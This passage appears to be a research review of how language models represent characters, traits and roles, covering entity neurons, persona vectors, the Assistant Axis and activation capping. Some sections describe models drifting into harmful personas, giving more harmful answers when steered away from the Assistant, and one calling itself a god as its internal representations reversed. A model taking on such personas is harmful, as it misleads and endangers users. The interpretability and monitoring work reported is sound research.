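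The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B short phrases about each of 200 popular entities, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron at the end of the name. They expressed each reading as z, the number of standard deviations above or below that neuron's average on 399 ordinary prompts. Each neuron's score for an entity was then

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

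The score is the square of a neuron's mean response to phrases about Trump, divided by the standard deviation (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). A neuron with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 81. One with the same mean and a standard deviation of 6 scores 13.5, because it responds to some of the phrases much more than to others. The score therefore favours neurons that track the person over those that track one fact about him.

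For 99% of the entities, the best neuron lay in the first six of the model's 28 layers, which fits the prediction that a named character's signature should begin in the early layers. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 on a normalised scale, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test.

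Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse. They took 109 questions that the model could answer, replaced the name with "X", and set the activation at "X" to an average over many entities. Then they switched on the neuron for the missing entity. The start of the right answer appeared among the model's top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on no neuron or another entity's neuron. So for some famous people, switching on one neuron in an early layer is enough to make the model answer as if the question had named them.

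The researchers chose the best strength for each entity, which makes the method look more effective, and multiplying an activation by −3 reverses its sign and may give it a value it would never normally take. The effects were also much weaker in the six other models they tested. But most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron, and acronyms and other languages gave similar results for other entities. This suggests that the neuron responds to the individual more than to a string of letters.

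### From "Where does he live?" to "Where do you live?"

All of these experiments asked models about entities rather than asking them to speak as one, which takes an extra step. In "Where does Sherlock Holmes live?" the name is a few tokens from the answer. In role-play, the name may appear once, at the top of a long conversation, and the user asks "Where do you live?" The model has to connect "you" with Holmes before it can retrieve the address.

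A model playing Holmes could recall facts about him in several ways. At each question, its attention heads might attend to the name at the top of the prompt. Or the model might gather information about Holmes at the start of each reply and use it for the rest of the reply. In the first case, replacing the activations at "Holmes" with those from an invented name before the reply begins should remove Baker Street from the answer, and so should blocking attention to the name during the reply. In the second, blocking attention to the name after the reply has begun would make little difference, because the model would already have gathered the information. No study that traces entity recall through a first-person reply has turned up.

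The missing experiment could combine the prompt "You are X" with the injection that Yona and colleagues used. If switching on Holmes's neuron at "X" made the model give its own address as Baker Street, recall in role-play would probably share its first step with ordinary recall. If the injection produced that answer to "Where does X live?" but not to "Where do you live?", recall in role-play would need a separate explanation.

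Some behavioural evidence suggests that speaking as a character does little to change which information a model uses. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote 480 scenes in which a character lacks a piece of information, for example because others discuss it out of earshot. Each scene was paired with a copy that differed only in the hidden fact, so that Zhang could correct for lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used information from speech they couldn't hear 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and from speech in a language they couldn't understand 67 points more often.

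Most of these models could correctly state what the character had perceived, but they used the hidden fact anyway. They did so nearly as often when Zhang asked them to write the line as the scene's author rather than in the first person. The first person may also make little difference to whether models use facts stored in their weights, but this is a guess, because the hidden facts were always in the prompt. However, five of the six proprietary models rarely used hidden facts.

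### Hiding the name

Nobody seems to have looked for this process inside a model, so the most direct evidence comes from removing the name and reading the replies. In Peng and Chen's masking experiment, only GPT-4o's average for character consistency fell significantly. That average combines five scores, which don't fall in the pattern you would expect from entity recall.

Hiding the character's name lowered GPT-4o's score for behaving like the character more than its scores for knowledge. If a name mainly supplied facts, the knowledge scores should have fallen most. The behavior score fell from 2.839 to 2.607, which accounts for half of the total loss. The score for talking like the character also fell significantly, from 3.024 to 2.938. The score for accurate knowledge fell only from 3.029 to 2.986, and the other two knowledge scores fell by similarly small amounts. None of these three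 drops was statistically significant.

One explanation is that the profiles and earlier dialogue already contained most of the facts a reply needed, so the model had little need to recall any. The name may also evoke the character's manner. A model trained on hundreds of scenes with a character can learn how he acts as well as facts about him, and a profile may convey his manner less fully than the facts. In that case, part of the name's effect would resemble that of a trait persona, and some of it might respond to trait directions.

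Both explanations remain possible, because a model could identify the hidden character from the other names left in the profiles. It would help to ask each model to guess the hidden character, then compare the losses for characters it guessed correctly with the losses for those it didn't. If the loss depends on recognition, nearly all of it should occur for the characters the model failed to guess.

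### Famous and invented characters with the same kind of profile

Another approach is to keep the names and compare famous characters with invented ones. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses 109 major characters from well-known films, series and games, and 102 characters invented by language models. Every profile follows the same 28-field outline, from birthplace to moral principles. The profiles of famous characters are a little longer, averaging 622 words against 551 for the invented ones.

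GPT-4o scored five models playing the characters in two settings. In the first, the models answered single interview questions, and GPT-4o scored them from 1 to 5. In the second, three characters shared a scene for 18 turns, and GPT-4o used a different scale.

| Model | Interview, famous | Interview, invented | Long scene, famous | Long scene, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.50 | 4.43 | 20.67 | 23.44 |
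| Qwen3-235B | 4.66 | 4.62 | 33.30 | 35.00 |
| Mistral-Small | 4.58 | 4.53 | 31.30 | 33.30 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 4.68 | 4.68 | 22.77 | 24.78 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4.53 | 4.54 | 38.10 | 42.63 |

In the interviews, famous characters scored slightly higher than invented ones in three models, and the difference was statistically significant in two of them. In the long scenes, invented characters scored higher in every model, but the difference was significant only for DeepSeek. Jun and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge may help with a single question, but that the profile and scenario dilute or compete with it as a scene goes on.

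That is plausible, but the scoring might produce the same pattern. In the long scenes, GPT-4o deducted points for each flaw it found. Its training data also covered the famous characters, so it may detect when one of them acts out of character in a way the profile doesn't mention. It couldn't detect the same mistake in an invented character.

The researchers also developed an attention measure to see which parts of the prompt a model draws on as a conversation grows. It takes the attention from the latest token to one segment, such as the profile or the conversation so far, and corrects for length:

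lift = (segment's share of attention) / (segment's share of tokens)

If a profile makes up 60% of the tokens and receives 30% of the attention, its lift is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so the model attends to it half as much as it would if attention were spread evenly across tokens.

This measure can show whether the conversation draws attention away from the profile, but not whether the model recalls anything from training. Stored knowledge isn't a segment of the prompt, so it would enter mainly through the name, which the measure groups with about 600 other words. The measure also averages over all the attention heads in a layer, whereas Ferrando and colleagues found the strongest effects in the heads that extract facts. A low lift for the profile therefore doesn't establish that the model is relying on stored knowledge, since it could just as well be relying on the conversation.

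Another experiment by Jun and colleagues comes closer to isolating identity. They swapped the personal details, including name, age and occupation, between famous and invented profiles and left the rest unchanged. Interview scores fell by 0.11 to 0.18 whether the profile was originally famous or invented. If fame itself helped, giving an invented character a famous name should have raised the score, so the small drops seem more likely to come from details that don't match. In contrast, rewriting moral characters as immoral ones lowered interview scores by as much as 0.82.

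So a famous name adds very little when the model has a full profile and the scores reward following it. Jun and colleagues warn that this may not hold for shorter or poorer profiles. The character prediction is also about facts that the profile leaves out, which the scores don't isolate. A model could recall all of Holmes's cases and score no higher on a test of whether its reply fits the profile.

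### What changes when a model plays Darwin

Holmes's address is a fact about Holmes, but a historical figure also comes with beliefs about the world, some of them false. Sturgeon and colleagues used such beliefs to test how far a role reaches into a model. The paper opens with Aristotle, but the main experiments used ten other historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five generic figures such as a Victorian spiritualist. (Sherlock Holmes was one of the additional fictional controls. His prompt included source text, so it wouldn't separate stored knowledge from reading.)

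For each figure, the researchers collected 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. They then induced the role in four ways:

- a prompt that described the person, the period and the limits of what they knew
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never gave the person's name
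- further training on 300 answers in character
- Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written account of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself

Playing a role tended to lower the truth probe's scores for all kinds of statement, so the researchers compared the sizes of the drops. If scores drop by 0.9 for falsehoods Darwin believed and by 1.9 for falsehoods he rejected, the gap is +1.0. In Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was +0.86 with the prompt, +0.46 with 32 biographical facts, +0.93 with training on answers and +0.56 with Open Character Training.

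The role therefore affects how the model processes the character's beliefs, but a positive gap doesn't mean that the model now represents those beliefs as true. On the scale from false (0) to true (1), training on answers moved them up by only 0.05, less than half as far as Open Character Training, the method behind the historical version of Llama described earlier. When challenged, the model trained on answers stood by the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time, against 62% for the historical version. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues' summary of their work, the model trained on answers, playing Darwin, asserts that the aether exists. When challenged, it backs down but stays in character, saying that physics lies outside his studies.

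The model also seems to represent what people of the time believed separately from what is true. A probe was 95.2% accurate at distinguishing falsehoods they believed from falsehoods they rejected, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's. This separation would let a model speak as Darwin without changing its own estimate of the facts. The probe still needs to be compared with a text-only baseline, because a language model wrote the two sets of statements from different instructions, and they may differ in wording as well as in whether people of the time would have believed them.

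These results don't show that the shift comes from recalling an individual. With 32 biographical facts in the prompt, the published gaps for Llama average 0.90 for the ten real people and 0.82 for the five generic figures. For Qwen 3 8B, the averages are 1.10 and 1.33. A generic Athenian chronicler, who has no biography to recall, produced about as large a gap as Thucydides in Llama and a larger one in Qwen. In these tests, the shift may depend more on the figure's period than on his identity.

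A control experiment partly supports this. The researchers replaced each person's biographical facts with a random mixture of facts about the other figures. In Llama, the gap fell from +0.88 to +0.67, so about three quarters of the effect remained even though the prompt no longer described a coherent individual. Neutral facts about unrelated topics gave a gap of about +0.35. In Qwen, however, the mixture gave a gap of −0.27, compared with +1.18 for the correct facts.

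The Llama numbers warrant some caution because they match the results for layer 30, where Sturgeon and colleagues report that the truth probe fell to chance on statements in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe works well, the gap for 32 biographical facts was about half as large. The comparison between real and generic figures would be more convincing if it also held at layer 56.

### A famous character without a name

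The biographical facts can also test a hard case for the character prediction, in which a prompt describes Holmes unmistakably but never names him. This would help show whether the predicted signature depends on the name.

Sturgeon and colleagues asked Llama five questions about its identity, covering its name, birthplace, period, occupation and the most important person in its life. After four biographical facts, a second model judged that 0.3% of the answers embodied the intended person. This rose to 25.1% after ten facts and 50.4% after 32. Results varied widely around that average, with the more famous people reaching 80% to 100% and some obscure ones staying at 0%.

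So a model can often identify a character without being given the name. The difference between famous and obscure figures is what we would expect if the model uses stored knowledge, because clues only help it identify someone it has read about. Some answers may have come directly from the clues, which could easily mention a birthplace or an occupation, but clues alone wouldn't explain why fame made such a difference.

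The prediction should therefore be that a named character's signature depends on the model identifying the individual, and a name is just the quickest way to do that. Where researchers should look depends on whether the prompt uses a name or a description. With a name, the model can identify the character at one token in the early layers. A description spreads partial clues over many tokens, so the model may identify Holmes only at the end of the description or at the start of the reply. Models can identify an unstated entity early when answering two-step questions, but those questions usually contain a single clue that is enough to identify it.

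An experiment could add the clues one at a time: a detective, who plays the violin, who shares rooms with a doctor, at 221B Baker Street. After each clue, researchers would check whether the neuron or feature that normally responds to "Sherlock Holmes" is active, and ask for a fact the prompt leaves out, such as the name of the speaker's brother. If the description and the name both recall facts through that neuron or feature, it should become active at about the same clue that first produces the answer "Mycroft". If the model answers "Mycroft" while the usual neuron or feature stays inactive, there must be another route to the same facts, and suppressing the one for the name wouldn't guarantee that the model can no longer recall the character.

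The correction also helps explain why the losses in Peng and Chen's experiment were small, since hiding a name removes only the quickest way to identify a character.

### An invented character with a long profile

The model has no stored facts about Edmund Tarrow, so without a profile it must make everything up. With a 550-word profile, it can answer questions about his childhood, work and enemies as consistently as it can for Holmes, and the scores from Jun and colleagues suggest that the replies would be about equally good. The character prediction can still be right only if the model takes its facts about Tarrow from the prompt and its facts about Holmes from the weights.

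The "known" feature may not distinguish these routes. Ferrando and colleagues measured it in short factual prompts that told the model nothing about the subject except its name. By the end of a long profile, the model has read many facts about Tarrow, and nobody seems to have checked whether the feature is active when his name comes up again. If it is, the feature marks that facts are available, whatever their source, and would be a poor marker for named characters.

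Another risk is that if Tarrow's profile makes him a cold detective who plays the violin and lives with a doctor, a model may fill in the rest from what it knows about Sherlock Holmes. In Sturgeon and colleagues' control, mixed biographical facts still produced much of the effect in Llama, which suggests that an imperfect match can be enough to shift a model's activations.

A cleaner test would give Holmes and Tarrow the same profile of entirely new details, such as kippers for breakfast and a sprained left wrist. The name would appear only once, before the profile. Because a token's activation depends only on the text up to that point, the activation at the name could not contain anything from the profile. Researchers would then ask each character about breakfast and about his brother.

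Blocking attention from all later tokens to the profile's details should remove the kippers for both characters but leave Mycroft for Holmes. Replacing the activations at Holmes's name with Tarrow's should remove Mycroft but leave the kippers. These results would be a double dissociation between reading about a character and recalling one. If the patch also removed the kippers, it would be disrupting the role as a whole, and the experiment would give no reason to treat stored knowledge as a separate mechanism.

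## Trait personas and steerable directions

Unlike a named character, a trait such as aloofness has no biographical facts, such as an address, for a model to recall. If a model handles traits differently from characters, it should have a direction for aloofness that works on any speaker, and a small push along it should make that speaker slightly more aloof. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, introduced a largely automatic way to look for such directions, and many later studies have used it.

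### From a description to a vector

The method starts with a written description of a trait and ends with a difference of means. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who use it in *PERSONA*, set out the steps:

1. A researcher describes the trait. For evil, the description in *Steering at the Source* (2026) mentions harming and manipulating people out of malice.
2. A strong language model turns the description into five pairs of opposed system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation), forty questions likely to bring out the trait, and a scoring guide. Half of the questions are for finding the direction and half for testing it.
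3. The model under study answers the questions, once with a prompt that encourages the trait and once with a prompt that suppresses it.
4. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard the unsuitable ones. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows the original procedure in keeping only answers that score at least 50 for both the trait and coherence.
5. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers and subtract.

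At a given layer, the persona vector is therefore

v = (mean activation when the trait is present) − (mean activation when it is absent)

Researchers can steer with this vector at a chosen strength α. They can also use it to monitor the trait by computing (h · v) / ‖v‖ for a new activation h, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. A rising value suggests that a prompt or further training is strengthening the trait. The original study demonstrated the method on traits such as evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement) and hallucination (making up facts), in models including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

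The filter in step 4 keeps only the answers that GPT-4.1-mini classifies as evil, so the vector may miss forms of the trait that GPT-4.1-mini doesn't detect. The prompts also affect what the vector represents. Geng and colleagues found that Qwen often didn't fully express a negative trait when the prompt only named it, so they added characters, for example telling the model that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. Using five characters for each end of a scale should dilute Baelish's other qualities, but it won't remove any that all five share.

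### How far a trait will move

Feng and colleagues applied the method to the Big Five, the standard dimensions of personality in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They made one vector for each end of each dimension, ten in all, and steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are some of the judge's scores for how strongly the answers showed each trait:

| Vector | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
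|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The first two rows fit the prediction that traits come in degrees. The other two depend heavily on the default Assistant, which already sounds dependable and, according to Feng and colleagues, resists selfishness because of its safety training.

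*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) found the same pattern among 53 traits in two models. All nine traits related to completing tasks, such as resourcefulness and curiosity, were strong without steering and barely increased with it. Steering most increased traits that the default Assistant lacks, such as exaggeration. A low steering score is therefore weak evidence that a model has no direction for a trait, because the model may already be expressing that trait.

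Steering can also harm a model's other abilities. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), which steers with features instead of persona vectors, reports a trade-off between expressing a personality and modelling language well. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) notes that steering towards low openness can make a model refuse to engage, although that might be a good portrayal of someone with low openness.

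Feng and colleagues report almost no such loss. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen's accuracy went from 0.71 to 0.70. But their system sets the steering strength separately for each question, and on MMLU it used values near zero, so the result gives little evidence about whether strong steering would leave a character's facts intact.

### Adding traits together

If traits are directions, a personality with several traits might be a weighted sum:

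v = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₁₀v₁₀

Feng and colleagues tested such sums with a personality questionnaire that they rewrote as scenarios and scored from 1 to 5. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), scores rose almost linearly with steering strength for nine of the ten vectors. Adding the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors raised extraversion by 1.13 points and openness by 0.20. Subtracting "solitary" from "outgoing" also raised extraversion by 1.13. The identical gains may mean extraversion had reached the top of the scale, in which case the test couldn't show whether the second vector added anything.

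Feng and colleagues describe their vectors as nearly perpendicular, but "nervous" and "careless" pointed in somewhat similar directions. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) also found overlaps, for example between agreeableness and openness, and forcing the directions to be perpendicular made steering much weaker. Some overlap is to be expected if the model learned traits from descriptions of people. In Geng and colleagues' set of 385 trait directions, two components accounted for 59% of the variation. One resembled intellectual competence and the other warmth, the same two dimensions psychologists find in human impressions of personality. Steering with an aloofness vector will therefore probably also make the model somewhat colder in general.

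Zeng and colleagues tested combinations more systematically, steering Qwen3-8B with all 171 possible pairs of 19 general traits. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. They called it destructive if both fell by more than 20 points. In the remaining pairs, one trait dominated.

| Traits the model shows by default | Constructive | One dominates | Destructive |
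|---|---|---|---|
| Both (3 pairs) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One (48 pairs) | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Neither (120 pairs) | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Simple addition thus worked for only 35 of the 120 pairs in which steering had to supply both traits. This result may understate how well addition works, because Zeng and colleagues added both vectors at the maximum strength, and their combined effect could have disrupted the model regardless of which traits they represented. The study did not include random vectors of the same length for comparison.

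### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* applies similar methods to whole roles. The researchers gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B five prompts for each of 275 roles and asked 240 questions under each prompt, for 1,200 answers per role. A judge labelled each answer as fully in role, partly in role or out of role. For each role, the researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations separately for answers fully in role and those partly in role.

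Next, they ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, analysts and consultants at the other.

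The Assistant Axis is a difference of means:

Assistant Axis = (mean for the default Assistant) − (mean for all roles played fully)

The axis was closely aligned with the first component, although the formula does not require this. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Some of this agreement may come from including partial answers, in which the model plays a role while still calling itself an AI, because they add variation between the Assistant and everything else.

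The 275 roles mix jobs, temperaments and non-human beings, which makes the results hard to interpret. Most of the roles nearest the Assistant are occupations, while those farthest from it are mainly artists, wanderers and spirits. The first component could therefore reflect similarity to the Assistant, the difference between jobs and fantasy, or both.

The researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits and found a similar first component, ranging from conscientious and calm to flippant and bitter. Roles and traits may share a mechanism, or both sets of answers may vary in how far they depart from the Assistant's usual manner. Removing the axis from both sets and checking what they still share would help distinguish these explanations.

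Steering along the axis changed the speaker's identity, manner and diction together, which a pure trait direction should not do. When asked to be an economist, Qwen normally still said that Alibaba had developed it, but after being steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

Steering towards the Assistant made models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful persona. The researchers also tried a gentler method, activation capping, which acts only when an activation's score along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

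h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length one and τ is 5. An activation that scores 3 moves up to 5, and one that scores 7 doesn't change. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same tests, so results on new tests might be a little worse.

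The axis also leaves out much of what distinguishes one persona from another. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing a demon than after playing an angel.

### Changing the speaker

A trait direction should still work when the speaker changes. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested an unusually large change of speaker in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using publicly released copies of OLMo-3-7B saved throughout its training. Copies from before the chat training have no Assistant to question, so the researchers had them continue texts about a character called Alex, who was evil in some texts and harmless in others. The resulting vector also made the finished chat model's answers more evil. Vectors for sycophancy, impoliteness and humour transferred as well, and usable vectors appeared within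 the first 0.22% of training.

They then compared descriptions, dialogues and narratives about an evil Alex. Without steering, the evil score was below 2 out of 100 in all three. A vector from narratives raised the score by 25.5 points in dialogues and 5.8 in narratives. A vector from dialogues raised it by 18.8 points in dialogues and 3.7 in narratives, though the gain in narratives was not statistically significant. The direction therefore transfers, but steering was much more effective in dialogues, whichever kind of text the vector came from.

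All of this involved only Alex and the Assistant, whereas Geng and colleagues tested a model on quotations from 256 characters. The median correlation between the model's trait profiles and human ratings was 0.33 across all 385 scales, and 0.40 across the 195 scales on which the model's pattern of related traits best matched the human one. The correlation was much higher for some characters, such as Michael Corleone from *The Godfather*, at 0.77 on those 195 scales.

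In these failures, the directions were picking up how a character talks, which can differ from what he is like. Little John's blunt lines scored as cold, though people rate him as a warm companion, and Aladdin's clever talk scored as studious and disciplined. The scores therefore mix traits with registers. Rewriting Little John's lines in gentler words, with the same content, would show how much of his cold score came from the wording.

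The Assistant's vector also differs between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built one in each of several languages and compared it with the English vector. The cosine similarity was 0.918 for languages with plenty of training text, 0.860 for a middle group and 0.713 for those with little. The vectors also became shorter in that order, so the model may represent the Assistant less distinctly, as well as somewhat differently, in languages with less training text.

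### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A persona vector usually comes from single answers to single questions. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such directions keep their meaning in longer conversations, though it studies factuality and ethics rather than personality, and most of its experiments use Gemma 3 27B.

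The researchers trained a linear probe to separate correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers. For each question, they calculated a margin by subtracting the incorrect answer's score from the correct answer's. If the correct answer scores 3 and the incorrect one −2, the margin is 5. If the scores become −1 and 2, the margin is −3 and the direction has reversed, with the incorrect answer now scoring higher.

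The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers. Within a few exchanges, the margins for basic science questions had turned negative. The probe might have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give instead of which was true, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to its training. The improved direction still reversed in two longer conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one about chakras, in which the model eventually called itself a god. The margins reversed only for questions related to the conversation and stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's answers also changed, and its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%.

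The reversals seem to depend on the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representation switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. After the model wrote a science-fiction story, the margins changed much less. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model adapts its representations to its current role without necessarily changing its underlying beliefs. This would fit Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that models playing historical figures mostly kept their own representation of what is true.

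The effect of steering could also reverse. Steering that made the model more likely to answer "yes" at the start made it less likely to do so after the chakra conversation. The same kind of steering kept its usual effect in the consciousness conversation.

Nobody has shown that aloofness reverses in this way. Researchers could test this by computing an aloofness direction from opening replies, then having the model play a warm nurse for twenty turns. If aloof replies then no longer scored higher on it than warm ones, the direction would fail the trait prediction, even if it had worked well at the start.

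Reversal would also complicate monitoring, because a falling score could mean either that the persona has changed or that the axis now means something else. *The Assistant Axis* reports that models drift away from the Assistant during conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. A change in persona looks like the better explanation here, because capping the score also prevented the harmful replies in the researchers' example conversations.

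### What kind of thing is a pirate?

A pirate has an occupation (robbing ships), a set of traits (reckless, greedy) and a famous way of talking. *The Assistant Axis* treats "pirate" as a role and ranks it among the five roles least similar to Qwen's default Assistant. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) groups it with "haiku" as a persona or mannerism that should appear in every answer, although a haiku is a verse form and has no occupation or traits.

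Four of the five pirate prompts in *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) mainly tell the model to use a pirate voice, with words such as "arr" and "matey". The fifth casts the model as a buccaneer telling tales aboard a ship. *Story Imprinting* (2026) emphasizes voice even more. In some of its stories, a character starts talking like a pirate partway through a conversation, and the writing instructions allow the character's original disposition to soften or disappear as long as the pirate vocabulary is unmistakable.

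A vector from prompts like these would probably capture mostly diction. A judge can easily detect words such as "arr", which may help explain why archetypes such as pirates, along with surface features such as punctuation, reached the highest peaks under steering in Bas and Novak's experiment.

Separating trait, role and register in a pirate vector would take three prompts: one for a reckless and greedy speaker, one for the captain of a ship that robs merchants, and one for an accountant who says "ye" and "matey". Researchers could then add an ordinary pirate vector to a model playing a plain-spoken accountant. If the model talked like a pirate but still recommended a cautious pension, the vector would belong with registers. If it kept to plain modern English but proposed stealing the pension fund, the vector would be closer to a trait.

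### Is Sherlock Holmes a sum of traits?

A model might also represent a named character as a combination of traits. *Where is the Mind?* hypothesizes that Holmes is a point in a space of persona directions, drawing on the map of 275 roles. But those roles are archetypes rather than individuals, and the evidence on how well traits add together comes from pairs of traits.

Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide that evidence in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*. They scored more than 2,100 fictional characters on eight tendencies from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as exploring possibilities and checking logic. Psychologists dispute the theory, and the researchers use it only as a set of labels. For each tendency, they subtracted the average activation of the ten lowest-scoring characters from that of the ten highest. For a pair of tendencies, they ranked the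 characters by the sum of both scores and computed a new direction in the same way. They then looked for the weights that brought the two single directions closest to the joint one:

u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + r

Here r is the residual, the part that no combination of the two can reproduce. The joint direction has length one, so a residual of length 0 would mean a perfect sum. These are the average lengths over twelve pairs:

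| Model | The matching two directions | Two unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 0.38 |

A residual of 0.38 is about 14% of the joint direction's squared length (0.38² ≈ 0.14), and one of 0.77 is about 59%. So the matching traits account for most of the joint direction. A character who ranks near the top for the pair will often rank near the top for one of the traits too, and using the same characters twice would make the weighted sum seem to fit better than it does. Some of the residual may also be chance, because ten characters are few. Computing a second joint direction from ten different characters would show how much. Zai and colleagues didn't test whether the weighted sum steers as well as the joint direction.

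The corresponding test for Holmes would subtract the default Assistant's average activation from his and fit the difference with many trait directions. Geng and colleagues' 385 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would explain up to 11% of a random vector's squared length on average (385 / 3,584), so they would have to explain much more of the Holmes difference than that. Researchers would then need to interpret the residual, because its length wouldn't show whether it contained his profession, his Victorian diction or facts about his life.

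Holmes's persona vector may contain almost no facts about him. It averages over every token of many answers, and a fact such as his Baker Street address matters in only a few of them, so the average mostly captures the manner his replies share. If the model retrieves his address only when someone asks for it, a sum of trait directions could match the vector almost perfectly and still leave out all the facts the model has learned about him. A good fit would therefore not refute the character prediction. Researchers would also have to steer the model with the fitted sum while it plays an invented detective, and ask the detective for his brother's name.

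## Positional roles: occupations and institutions

The prompt "You are a central banker" gives a model a lot of information about the role, even without naming an individual or a listener. A central banker sets interest rates and watches inflation, whether a journalist or a finance minister is asking. "You are a friend" is much less complete, because the right reply depends on whose friend the speaker is.

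A positional role doesn't need a counterpart because it depends on a place in society. These places differ in how many people their holders' decisions affect. A parent decides for a household, a hospital administrator for hundreds of staff, and a central banker for an entire economy. A model that has learned this might represent roles in order of reach along some direction. Positions, unlike traits, don't come in degrees, so the ordering would have to be across different roles rather than within a single role.

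### From worried parent to World Bank president

*The Granularity Axis* looks for such an ordering among 75 roles, 15 at each of five levels. The researchers gave each model five prompts per role and asked 240 questions under each prompt. That produced 90,000 replies per model, plus 1,200 from the default Assistant. They averaged the activations over each role's replies at layer 18 and took a difference of means:

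Granularity Axis = (mean for levels 4 and 5) − (mean for levels 1 and 2)

These are the average scores along the axis, in units that differ between the models:

| Level | Example | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Individual | Worried parent | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| 2. Group | Community organizer | 11.1 | 1.2 |
| 3. Organization | Hospital administrator | 17.3 | 2.1 |
| 4. Institution | Central bank governor | 22.6 | 3.2 |
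| 5. Nation or above | World Bank president | 23.3 | 3.3 |

The scores rise at every step, although the top two levels almost tie. In Qwen3-8B, the axis had a cosine similarity of 0.972 with the first principal component, which accounted for 52.6% of the variation among the roles. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 0.960 and 42.5%. The order also held in Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, with similarities of 0.981 and 0.963, but the first component accounted for less of the variation than in the smaller model from the same family (46.0% and 31.2%). The larger models seem to distinguish roles in more ways besides scale.

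The order alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula for the axis already uses four of the five levels. The researchers shuffled the 75 labels 20,000 times and built a new axis from each shuffle. In Qwen3-8B, 13% of these axes put their shuffled labels in order at least as well as the real axis did, and in Llama 7% did. With so many dimensions and so few roles, a difference of means can separate almost any two groups. The match with the first component is much harder to get by chance, since only about one shuffle in 1,000 matched it as closely as the real axis did.

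That component still depends on the choice of roles. The researchers picked these 75 to differ in scale, so scale is unsurprisingly the largest difference among them. Among the mixed roles in *The Assistant Axis*, the largest difference was resemblance to the Assistant. The two axes overlap only a little (cosine similarities of 0.23 and 0.35), and removing the Assistant Axis did not change the order of the 75 roles.

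The prompts also indicated each role's level. Three of the five named it, and all five included a description of the role. The central bank governor's description, for example, mentions decisions that affect millions. Replies to the two prompts that didn't name the level still showed the same order, but a program that read only the descriptions could probably have sorted the roles too. People could, since five raters who hadn't seen the original labels agreed with them for 88% of the roles and moved the other nine up one level. One of the nine was the central bank governor, whom they placed at the same level as the World Bank president.

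### Steering towards the large scale

The researchers then steered the two smaller models by adding or subtracting four times the axis as the models generated their answers. GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers from 1 (concerns close to home) to 5 (institutions and whole populations).

On 12 questions about personal problems, such as how a family should adjust its grocery budget, steering upwards raised Llama's average score from 2.00 to 3.17. Nine of the 12 answers scored higher. Qwen's average rose only from 2.17 to 2.67, and seven of its answers kept the same score.

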